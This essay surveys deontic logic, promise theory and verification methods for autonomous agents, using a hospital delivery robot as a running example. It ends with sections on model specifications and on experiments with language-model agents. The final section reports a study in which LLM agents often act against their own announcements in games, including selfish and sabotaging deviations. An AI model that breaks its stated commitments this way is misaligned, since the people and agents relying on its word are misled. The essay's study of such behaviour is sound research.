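Software from the robot's supplier composed the message that the robot sent the nurse, so it is unclear who made the promise. Bergstra and Burgess intend their definitions for humans and intelligent artificial agents. For objects without intelligence, they imagine an intelligent agent promising on the object's behalf, and they leave the details to future work. Promising on an object's behalf is hard to reconcile with Burgess's rule that agents can make promises only about themselves.

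One of their examples suggests a practical answer. A provider sells a machine with promises about its average running time and energy use. If users are disappointed with the machine, they can trust the provider less. They could instead treat the figures as scientific hypotheses and revise them, but they would need to know how the provider arrived at them. In the same way, the hospital can count the robot's late deliveries against its supplier. Trusting only this robot less would do little good if the supplier could replace it with an identical model.

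*A process algebra based framework for promise theory* (Bergstra, Bethke and Burgess, 2007) gives a notation for promises about other agents. A supplier can, for example, promise the hospital that its robot will deliver medicine to the nurse. If the robot is subordinate to the supplier, this promise implies an obligation for the robot. An autonomous robot instead has to promise to comply with the supplier, and then also promises the delivery to the nurse. The paper recommends replacing promises about other agents with voluntary ones wherever possible. But a robot that arrives with its software installed looks more like a subordinate than a volunteer, and for subordinates the formalism relies on an obligation.

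The paper also concedes that its method cannot capture the logical essence of a promise, and that doing so would require "specific versions of deontic logic". Process algebra describes the order in which agents act. In the paper's example, two colleagues each offer a third a lift. He accepts the first offer and declines the second because he can't travel in two cars, and the second driver then withdraws the offer. The algebra can be used to check whether this sequence follows the rules, but it doesn't sharply distinguish a promise from any other message. Bergstra and Burgess later argued that obligations aren't needed to explain most promises, but they didn't produce a logic of promises to replace the deontic logic that the 2007 paper called for.

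### Promissory Update Semantics

Kurji's own system, Promissory Update Semantics, represents a promise as a series of changes to a model of what agents know, believe and owe. When the robot promises the nurse a delivery, the full series is:

1. Check that the nurse isn't opposed to the delivery.
2. Check that, as far as the nurse knows, the robot is able to make it.
3. Give the robot an obligation to the nurse to make it.
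4. Give the nurse a strong belief that the robot will make it.

The model contains rankings of possible worlds. Before the promise, worlds with and without a delivery count as equally ideal. Step 3 deletes every link that ranks a world without the delivery as at least as ideal as a world with it. Step 4 changes the nurse's plausibility ranking, putting all the worlds in which the robot will deliver above all those in which it won't.

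Other messages use different steps. A command requires a check of the speaker's authority and creates an obligation, but need not change anyone's beliefs. An assertion changes beliefs, though less thoroughly, and creates no obligation. Promise theory leaves out step 3, which creates the obligation, so the robot's promise is much like a confident assertion about what it will do. Bergstra and Burgess can still call that a promise, but it gives the nurse only a forecast of the robot's behavior.

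The model keeps separate rankings for each pair of agents and each source of obligation, such as law, authority or promising. In Kurji's example, Sally promises a colleague that she won't take the next client, and then her boss orders her to do so. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they belong to different rankings. The robot's obligations to the nurse and to the infection-control team can coexist in the same way, but the model doesn't determine which one the robot should follow.

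Its treatment of forgotten promises is also incomplete. Kurji says that, on the expectation view, the obligation disappears when the promisee stops believing in it. But steps 3 and 4 change different rankings, so removing the belief leaves the obligation in place. The expectation view needs another rule to connect the two rankings. It also needs a rule that lets the nurse release the robot, because making promises only deletes links and a release would have to restore them.

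### Goals and preferences in place of obligations

A more radical proposal treats neither promises nor obligations as primitive. Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, remove the obligation operator and write specifications in ordinary logic. A specification consists of the agent's beliefs, its goals, a list of actions and other assumptions the agent may add, and a ranking of the possible results. The agent looks for additions that make every goal true and give a result that no alternative outranks. Something counts as obligatory if it is true in all the best results.

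All goals are strict, so any rule that an agent might break has to include the less desirable alternative. In a library, for example, the goal is that a borrower either doesn't keep a book past its return date or becomes liable to a fine. With the usual route blocked, the robot's goals might be:

- It delivers by noon or sends a lateness notice.
- It stays out of the isolation corridor or reports a violation.
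- It delivers by noon only if it goes through the corridor.

The last goal states a physical fact. The robot can deliver through the corridor and report a violation, or stay out and send a notice. If the hospital ranks a violation as worse than a notice, the robot stays out. If the patient's life is in danger, the ranking can favour the delivery without a change to the goals.

Kowalski and Satoh compare this with the usual practice in optimisation. Someone colouring a map has strict constraints, such as giving neighbouring countries different colours, and a separate preference for using few colours. A program can find an acceptable solution quickly and keep improving it while there is time. A robot stuck behind a cleaning machine could work the same way.

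They treat Ross's paradox as a confusion between what follows from an obligation and what satisfies it. The obligation to deliver the medicine or burn it still follows from the obligation to deliver it. But burning the medicine isn't part of any best result, so a robot following this method would never choose to do it. For an agent that has to act, this is a better answer than changing the rules of inference.

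Some results are still odd. Lateness becomes obligatory once it is certain, as it does when worlds are ranked from best to worst. Kowalski and Satoh get a similar result for Chisholm's example, in which Jones ought not to go once he isn't going. They reply that the agent doesn't need to bring about what is already the case. Their reply is enough for choosing the next action, but not for deciding whether the supplier owes the ward compensation.

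Obligations have probably not disappeared either. Kowalski and Satoh say that one can read every goal as if it had an obligation operator in front of it. Their goals can be personal aims, orders from an authority or physical constraints, all with the same formal properties. The specification therefore needs a label to show that the corridor rule came from the infection-control team and that the blocked route resulted from a broken machine.

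The approach combines promises well with other requirements. One of Kowalski and Satoh's sample goals is that if an agent promises to do something, it happens. This general goal turns each recorded promise into a requirement. Another sample goal is that no agent harms another, which protects the visitor without any promise. However, the goal about promises doesn't mention a promisee, so an engineer would have to add the nurse and her power to release the agent from its promise. A hospital that admits robots from several suppliers also needs the approach to handle several agents with different goals and beliefs. Kowalski and Satoh describe this extension as perhaps the most important remaining challenge.

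### Explanation, expression and engineering

Promises can't explain every obligation. Suppose the robot ought to keep its promise to the nurse because its supplier has promised that the robot will keep its promises. The supplier then needs a reason to keep that promise, and another promise would only raise the same question. At some point the explanation needs a norm that people ought to keep their promises, or some other moral reason that doesn't come from a promise. Bergstra and Burgess could avoid the regress by asking only how far observers trust the supplier. That would be consistent, but it would no longer address what the supplier owes. Obligations help to explain why a promise binds, but they don't explain why the nurse should expect this particular robot to be on time, which she can judge only from its record.

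Promises and obligations are closer to equal in their ability to express requirements, but obligations are harder to translate into promises than the reverse. An engineer can express the robot's promise as an obligation, but has to add the nurse as the counterparty, her power to release the robot, the message that created the obligation, and a list of who knows about it. This makes the formula longer without changing what the robot has to do. Expressing the corridor rule as a promise requires every robot to promise to comply. This changes the requirement, because a robot that hasn't promised no longer breaks a rule by entering the corridor.

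For engineering, a translation must also stay correct when requirements change. If the robot's software stores the noon delivery as a plain obligation, nothing in the formula connects the delivery to the nurse who requested it. If she cancels, the robot may still deliver medicine that the patient no longer needs. If the software stores the corridor rule only as the supplier's promise, a software update that withdraws the promise would also remove the ban, even though the infection-control team still wants it. An engineer can use one format for both requirements, provided each entry records where it came from and who may remove it.

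## Building deontic rules into a machine and checking compliance

To build deontic rules into a machine, engineers usually choose a code of conduct, write it as formulas, and add facts about where the machine will operate. A program then draws conclusions from the formulas and facts. It can check each action just before the machine takes it, or check a model of the whole machine before it is switched on.

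Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, calls a machine whose designer selects its rules a mere rule follower, because any moral sophistication lies with the designer. Bench-Capon also thinks it is impossible to foresee every exception to a rule. A proof can therefore show that a robot follows the hospital's code, but not that the code is right for every patient.

### Two robots in intensive care

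The 2006 proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues is an early and unusually clear version of this method. Its facts include general truths about time and action as well as particular ones, such as the hospital's floor plan. A program called a theorem prover then searches for a proof that an action is permissible. Robots should take only permissible actions and perform all obligatory ones, subject to ties and conflicts between actions. If the software can't settle a case, the robot stops and people work out the answer with a tool that lets them query the prover. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a program that has passed every test may still fail the next one.

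Their example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is slowly regaining her strength. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

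| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | R1 switches off the life support. |
| O | R2 does not delay the painkiller. |
| J-star | R1 switches off the life support and R2 delays the painkiller. |
| O-star | R1 does not switch off the life support and R2 does not delay the painkiller. |

The best outcome is that both robots refrain. It is bad if only R2 misbehaves, worse if only R1 does, and worst if both do. Bringsjord and colleagues use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows from each code. It follows only from O-star. J and J-star fail because they require R1 to switch off the life support, and O fails because it places no requirement on R1.

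A person could work this out by hand, and the ranking of outcomes already contained the moral judgement before the prover ran. But a gap like the one in O would be hard to notice in a rulebook with hundreds of entries, and the same kind of query could find it.

The proof also has to assume that the robots do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues limit this assumption to what they call stringent obligations, where a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something. In Horty's logic, which they use, the limit has no effect. If a robot has an obligation at some moment, it has that obligation on every history through that moment. Each of its choices therefore guarantees that it has the obligation, so it also ought to see to it that it has it. Every obligation is then stringent, and the proof is assuming that the robots never violate any obligation. The query about O-star shows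 that obedient robots would produce the best outcome, but someone still has to show that these robots are obedient.

Bringsjord and colleagues admit three problems with the method:

- People who work with the robots will sometimes violate their own obligations, and the method makes no provision for this. A hospital version of Chisholm's paradox, about a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation, produces a contradiction in standard deontic logic (SDL).
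- Proofs in expressive logics can take a long time. They expected a working system to need at most about four million formulas, and thought that computers could already reason over that many quickly enough.
- The method can't help where people are unable to state a code. They recommend that engineers keep robots out of life-or-death situations if nobody can express the governing principles in clear English.

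The four codes do not address the intention behind an act such as the second robot's giving of a painkiller. A large dose may relieve pain and also shorten the patient's life, and many people think that whether it is permissible depends on what the doctor intends. In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for such cases. It permits an act with good and bad effects if the act is not forbidden in itself, the good sufficiently outweighs the bad, the agent intends only the good, and the bad effect is not the means to the good one. Giving the painkiller can meet these conditions. Switching off the life support does not meet them, even though five lives outweigh one, because the patient's death is the means of obtaining the organs.

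Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their program on versions of the trolley problem. It allowed diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of several, but not pushing someone into the trolley's path. Such a checker needs access to the machine's goals and plans, because two robots can give the same injection with different aims.

### Checking a model of the whole machine

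Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, built the first model checker for obligations under Horty's dominance ought. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formula is true of a system by examining the ways the system can behave. Their system is an automaton, a diagram of states and of the actions that lead from one state to another. Each step has a number for its value. To find out whether a machine ought to see to it that p, the program does the following:

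1. For each action the machine can take now, it finds the best and worst values of all the courses of events that begin with that action.
2. It discards an action if even its best value is below the worst value of some other action.
3. It tests whether every course of events that begins with a remaining action makes p true. If so, the machine has the obligation.

A positive answer means that the values in the model imply the obligation, so a controller that always chooses an optimal action will meet it. The machine may still fail to do what it ought to do if its controller doesn't always choose an optimal action.

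The second step can miss obligations that hold under Horty's definition. In the earlier hospital example, waiting still dominated entering the isolation corridor when waiting behind a stationary machine was worth only 2.5. But waiting is then worth between 2.5 and 8 and entering between 2 and 3, so the two ranges overlap. If the engineer modelled the cleaning machine only as uncertainty about what the robot's actions lead to, the program keeps both actions and finds no obligation to stay out.

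Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a published controller for cars that join and leave a highway. It found that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions forever, because a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did. Even the obligation to avoid a collision at the next step failed wherever a collision was possible. These results follow from stit logic's strict version of "ought implies can", under which an agent is obliged to do only what it can guarantee. This suits traffic badly, because people expect drivers to reduce risks that they can't eliminate.

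In a second model, the other car caused a collision only if the first car refused to yield. When yielding had a high value, the first car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and aggressive driving became permissible. But a preference for cautious driving could remove an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early. A manager who rejects deriving obligations from numbers could still use the program to see the effect of changing the numbers.

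Such a check covers only the state in which it starts. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that an obligation to make something true at the next moment may no longer hold by then if the agent acts badly in the meantime. An engineer must therefore repeat the check for the states the machine reaches by mistake.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. These rules make a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that the rules allow a car to contribute to a crash between two others, for example by braking repeatedly. The criticism is fair, but the logic adds little support for it, because rules that place no duty on a car about other people's accidents already permit this. The formula also covers only accidents that the car makes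 certain, whereas repeated braking usually just makes a crash more likely.

### Supervising a machine that learns

Model checking needs a diagram of how the machine behaves, which may not exist for a machine that learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on those that earn the most. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) builds on a supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each step, the supervisor writes the current situation and the rules in defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover derives which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them from the agent's options. If every action is forbidden, it leaves only those that violate the rules least.

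Neufeld added the prover to training as well. The agent received a penalty, recorded in a separate score, whenever it chose an action that the prover had shown to be forbidden. It learned to minimize violations and to earn as much ordinary reward as it could within that limit.

The test was a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a grid of fifteen squares. The agent earned 500 points for winning and 200 for eating the ghost while it was blue. The main norm required the agent to be benevolent. Further rules established that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

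| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| With penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, the agent still ate a ghost about once in seven games. The supervisor alone stopped this completely, but the agent played badly because it had learned a strategy it could no longer carry out. A delivery robot trained without the corridor rule would likewise keep planning routes through the isolation corridor and turning back at the door. With both methods, the agent won most often and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by colliding with it just as the ghost turned blue.

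Changing the rulebook was also easy. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the agents trained with penalties behaved exactly like the ordinary agent. The prover worked out which moves now deserved a penalty, so nobody had to do it by hand.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which behaviour minimises violations, since doubling every penalty doubles every total. But one of the two learning methods adds the penalties to the ordinary score, so somebody still has to give them enough weight to outweigh the gains from breaking a rule. The other method avoids this problem by minimising violations first and using the ordinary score only afterwards.

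The penalties also have two flaws that would matter to the hospital. First, when one rule overrides another, the agent isn't penalized for breaking the weaker one, so it has no incentive to avoid the conflict. A robot that may enter the isolation corridor in emergencies would not learn to set off earlier. The second flaw is more serious and concerns duties that arise when another duty is breached. Suppose the robot ought to deliver on time and, if it doesn't, to send a notice. The prover marks everything other than delivering as forbidden, so the robot receives the same penalty for sending the notice as for doing nothing. Neufeld suggests that penalties might depend on how much of the code an action violates.

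### From camera images to legal facts

In Pac-Man, the supervisor can read the ghost's position directly from the game. A hospital robot has to infer from its sensors whether it is in the corridor, and any mistake becomes a false premise in the proof. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes matter.

In one simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The laws, written in defeasible deontic logic, forbid pushing the cube into the centre cell. The arm can get permission by first pushing the cube to a checkpoint, where a sign turns green. If the cube has already been in the centre before it reaches the checkpoint, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. The arm plans with a world model, a learned model that predicts what each push will do. Other software estimates the cube's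 position and the sign's colour from the world model's internal state. The planner then discards any push that is likely to break a law.

In 400 runs with these laws, the arm obeyed them 64.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for an arm that ignored them. The law-abiding arm reached its goal less often, in 66.2% of runs compared with 99.8% for the other, partly because a single violation could turn the sign red and end the task. The law-abiding arm did respond to the exception. When it was possible to push the cube into the centre, the arm did so on 7.4% of occasions when this was forbidden and 53.5% when it was permitted.

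Most failures came from perception. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position, obedience rose to 93%. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells about 13 cm wide, but the worst 1% of errors were larger than a cell. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised obedience to 88.7% without better perception. A hospital could likewise have its robot keep its distance from the door of the isolation corridor, although no reasonable margin would cover the largest errors.

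False facts also trigger duties that don't apply. One law required the arm to push the cube out of the centre if the cube had entered illegally. This duty came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish between complying with norms according to one's beliefs and according to the actual facts, and give conditions under which the two coincide. They diverged in many of the violations by Waldner's arm, where the software had reasoned correctly from a wrong position.

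Even with perfect perception, somebody has to decide what "in the centre cell" means. Waldner and colleagues took the recorded runs of the law-abiding arm and applied four definitions to the ban on the centre cell:

| What counts as entering | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Any part of the cube, at any point on its path | 65.5% |
| Any part of the cube, but only when it is at rest | 83.3% |
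| The middle of the cube, at any point on its path | 94.8% |
| The middle of the cube, but only when it is at rest | 97.8% |

The arm moved exactly the same way under all four definitions, so a supplier could accurately report either that its robot obeys the corridor rule nearly always or that it does so only about two-thirds of the time. Waldner and colleagues recommend that whoever drafts a rule also specify how to measure compliance with it. For infection control, the definition that covers any part of the robot at any time is probably right.

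In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the laws during a run. They added a law that required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell, and cancelled any permission to be in the centre. When the laws changed, the cube was in the centre in 152 of 400 runs, and in most of those it had been there legally. The arm pushed it out by the next step in 114 of the 152. The hospital would need a similar provision if it closed a corridor while a robot was inside.

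### The cost of inference and the choice of logic

Bringsjord and colleagues worried about speed in 2006, but it was not a problem for the robot arm, which took 16.6 milliseconds to make each legal decision and 12.5 seconds to plan a single push. However, it had only about a dozen laws, written in a logic designed for fast computation. For defeasible deontic logic, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic is harder in the worst case, because checking whether a set of its formulas is consistent is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every input. They show that under certain conditions choosing the least bad option reduces to a standard optimisation problem, so engineers can use existing solvers. The running time of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The 2006 estimate of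 four million formulas is therefore not enough to predict the running time, which depends at least as much on what the formulas can express.

Engineers also have to choose between logics that give different answers. In the preface to the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complain that research on ethical machines seems to have overlooked problems well known to deontic logicians, such as paradoxes and conflicting norms. The complaint fits some of the systems here. According to Shea-Blymyer, the dominance ought can't properly express an obligation that is impossible to fulfil, so it is a poor choice for a robot that is already late. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* turns each obligation into a constraint that excludes every situation where it is unmet. This suits a planner looking for a lawful route, but if the robot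 has already broken the rule, the program has no solution unless the engineer removes the constraint.

In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre don't expect researchers to agree on a single best deontic logic for a long time, so they make the logic replaceable. They define each deontic logic inside classical higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose system. Existing provers for higher-order logic and programs that search for counterexamples can then work with all of these logics. They later developed this approach into a workbench called LogiKEy.

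Their test case comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A separate agreement requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company has processed some data unlawfully. In SDL, these statements contradict each other, so they imply anything, including an obligation to kill the boss. In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional obligation and in a version of input/output logic, the company has to erase the data. For input/output logic, the provers found the proof within a few milliseconds.

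The encoding only approximated input/output logic, because it considered at most three requirements together. That is enough for this example, but with a larger rulebook the software might miss a duty that depends on four requirements. Its answer that a duty does not follow would then be less reliable than its answer that one does.

A workbench of this kind lets a hospital compare several logics on its own rules before it commits to one, but somebody still has to recognise the right answer. Benzmüller and colleagues could reject SDL for the data protection case because its conclusion, that killing the boss is a legal duty, was obviously wrong. A wrong conclusion about whether a robot may use a staff lift would be much easier to miss. The provers are at least good at finding contradictions that people overlook. One of them found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in a well-known version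 of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

A large language model can now read the hospital's rulebook and draft a formula for each rule, which a prover can then use. Bringsjord and colleagues had assumed that machines would be unable to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future, so an engineer could not simply give a robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and tell it to obey them. Having a language model draft the formulas and a prover reason with them is attractive because a prover gives the same answer to the same question every time and can show each step. But a prover can't detect that a formula differs in meaning from the rule it is supposed to express, and even experts make mistakes of this kind when they write formulas.

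One of Mobileye's rules is that right of way is given, not taken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this as an obligation on each car not to proceed unless all the others have given way. They then noticed that a car sliding on a wet road, which can't avoid proceeding, could satisfy the formula only by making all the others give way. In their replacement, a car that lacks the right of way does not proceed. Their logic treats this as equivalent to "the car does not proceed or it has the right of way", so the sliding car is still obligated to see to it that it has the right of way.

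Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to hurt people or to let them get hurt by doing nothing, causes a similar problem. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for it, which states that if something would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that it does not happen. Because "ought" implies "can" in Horty's logic, the formula is false whenever a person could suffer an injury that some robot is unable to prevent, and a hospital where this is possible would be adopting a false axiom if it used the formula.

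The logic helps to find such errors because an engineer can use a prover to derive what follows from a formula and show the results to the managers who wrote the rule. They may not be able to read O¬c, but they can say whether a sliding car should make other drivers stop. Once the machine is in use, Waldner and colleagues' software logs which law applied to each decision and which facts the decision relied on, so an investigator can tell whether a violation came from the reasoning or from a wrong estimate of the cube's position. A language model that judged each action directly could also explain its judgments, but nobody could check those explanations against a fixed set of rules in the same way.

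Engineers could also use language models to expose ambiguities before the robot goes into service. Two models could each translate the corridor rule into a formula, and a solver could look for a situation where one formula permits something that the other forbids. For example, it might find a case where the robot waits outside the isolation corridor with its front wheels over the line. The infection-control team could then decide whether that counts as entering.

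## Rules and promises in language-model agents

Many engineers now skip the formulas and let a language model both read an agent's rules and choose its actions. A language model learns to predict text by training on a huge number of examples, and its developer then trains it further to behave in particular ways. If such a model controlled the hospital robot, it might receive the corridor rule only as an English sentence.

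### How the rules reach the model

Developers put some rules into a model through training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its method Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers during training, using a document of principles called the constitution. Anthropic also uses the constitution to create artificial training examples, according to The Decoder.

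Other rules arrive as instructions while the model is in use. The hospital could start every session with "Never enter the isolation corridor", and a nurse could then ask for a delivery by noon.

Neither method uses a symbol like O. After training, the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and an engineer can't simply find the corridor rule among them and delete it. A written instruction is easy to find and change, but it only adds to the text the model works from. Neufeld's supervisor took forbidden moves away from the Pac-Man agent, whereas a model that reads "Never enter the isolation corridor" can still enter it, so the hospital has to test how often the model follows the instruction.

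### Prohibitions, defaults and promises in two published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, dates from January 2026.

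Both documents contain strict prohibitions. Anthropic calls its prohibitions "hard constraints", and one forbids Claude to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. In March 2026, OpenAI distinguished hard rules, most of them prohibitions, from defaults that others can override. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version of the Model Spec keeps firm safety boundaries.

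An advantage of prohibitions is that they can't conflict with each other unless one of them forbids doing nothing, because an agent can otherwise obey them all by doing nothing. The robot faces a conflict at 11:40 only because it also has a delivery to make.

Much of OpenAI's other guidance works as defaults, including some that the October revision added on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. A chain of command determines which instruction prevails. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the model direct it within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. This resembles Horty's prioritised defaults, with instructions ranked by who gave them. But no separate program works out the result, so the model itself has to judge whether two instructions conflict.

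Anthropic relies less on rules. The Decoder reports that rigid rules now apply only to the hard constraints, because Anthropic wants its models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules." Yuval Shany points out in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution also ranks priorities and separates strong duties from weak ones. A weak duty presumably works much like a default. Broad principles may help in situations that nobody foresaw, but they make compliance harder to check, since people may disagree about whether a robot showed enough care even when they can all see whether it entered a corridor.

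The clearest promises come from the companies rather than the models. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI states that it is training its models to follow the document's principles. This fits Burgess's rule that agents can promise only their own behaviour, because training is something OpenAI does. OpenAI doesn't promise that the models will comply. It conceded in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it conceded the same about the October 2026 version. Anthropic likewise concedes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

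Anthropic has also made promises to its models. According to BestHub's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution*, it commits to preserving the weights of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before it retires them. In Singh's terms, Anthropic is the debtor and the model is the creditor, although the model would probably depend on people to complain if Anthropic broke a promise. By contrast, OpenAI's chain of command lets a user change a default because of the user's place in the ranking, without the model having promised that user anything.

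OpenAI measured its models' overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. All three models predate the October 2026 revision. The tests also cover personality and tone, so a hospital couldn't tell from these totals how often a model breaks a hard rule.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, two models could agree on every example in the document and still act differently in a difficult case, such as when the only route to the ward is through the isolation corridor.

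### The word "must"

A model that works from English has to recognise which sentences state obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models do this by meaning or by looking for words such as "must". They took 445 sentences from a collection about duties, such as those of a parent, and 445 from a collection of everyday situations that they treated as involving no obligation. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", in versions with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to".

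The table gives the share of sentences that each model labelled deontic.

| Model | Everyday, without the words | Everyday, with the words | Duties, without the words | Duties, with the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
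| Qwen-7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

Park and colleagues summarise the result as over 90% of everyday sentences, but only the two GPT-4o models reached that level. Some of these answers may also be right, since "You should take an umbrella" is arguably a deontic sentence even if nobody has a duty to take one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the words.

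The comparison with people is better evidence of a bias. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding words such as "must" to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. People seem to consider what the sentence is about as well as whether it contains such words.

For a hospital, missed duties may be more serious than false ones. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences about duties when they lacked words such as "must". Such a model could therefore treat the rule "Robots wait outside the isolation corridor" as a description of what robots usually do. The models also hardly distinguished strong words from weak ones. On average, they labelled as deontic 86% of everyday sentences with "must" and 79% of those with "should", so a hospital that uses "must" for requirements and "should" for advice can't assume that a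 model will distinguish the two.

The models made fewer mistakes when Park and colleagues showed them two sentences that were obligations and two that weren't, and asked for reasoning. The examples were chosen so that wording alone didn't distinguish the two kinds. The average share of everyday sentences labelled deontic fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for duties stayed at 95%.

Labelling a sentence is different from acting on it, however. In another test, which used 110 scenarios where somebody couldn't fulfil an obligation, the wording had little effect on whether the models answered that compliance was still mandatory. The models are also old by now. The study doesn't establish that a current robot would treat every "should" as binding, but it gives engineers a reason to test the same rule in several wordings. A rule can't guide a robot reliably if the robot follows "must wait outside"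 but overlooks "waits outside". A model that drafts formulas for a prover could make the same mistakes.

### Breaking an announcement in a game

If rules are unreliable, engineers might ask agents to announce what they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games where all players acted at the same time. Each model read the rules, the action it had supposedly announced and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private.

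Across the models, an agent's choice differed from its announcement in an average of 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by their effect on the agent and on the group. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when the game allowed it.

| Kind | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Example | Rate |
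|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | A player announced high effort on a joint project but cuts it to match the laziest player, whose effort sets everyone's reward. | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | A diner announced a cheap dish but orders an expensive one, and the table splits the bill. | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better | Better | A diner announced an expensive dish but orders a cheap one. | 27.7% |
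| Sabotaging | No better | No better | The only player who announced that they would volunteer backs out, and everyone loses. | 19.3% |

Breaking an announcement in such a game is not always wrong. In the project game, a player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the player's own effort. Suppose one player has announced an effort of 5 and another has announced 1. Keeping to 5 would give the first player 3 − 10 = −7, whereas dropping to 1 would give 3 − 2 = 1. The lowest effort is 1 either way, so nobody else loses anything, and the other players would have no reason to refuse to release the first player from the announcement.

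Shi and colleagues also assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same choices, and told each model to maximise its own payout. They call every mismatch between announcement and action a lie, which seems too strong for an agent that didn't choose the words and is following its instructions. They argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. That may be true, but a model that wrote its own announcement might announce what it was going to do.

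The results still give little reason to rely on such announcements. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. With three players, each token contributed returns half a token to the contributor, so a player always earns the most by keeping everything. One in six of the assigned announcements was to contribute nothing, so an agent that always kept all its tokens would break its announcement five times out of six, or 83% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B had exactly this rate. Other players would have learned nothing from these models' announcements and could have predicted their behaviour better from the payoffs.

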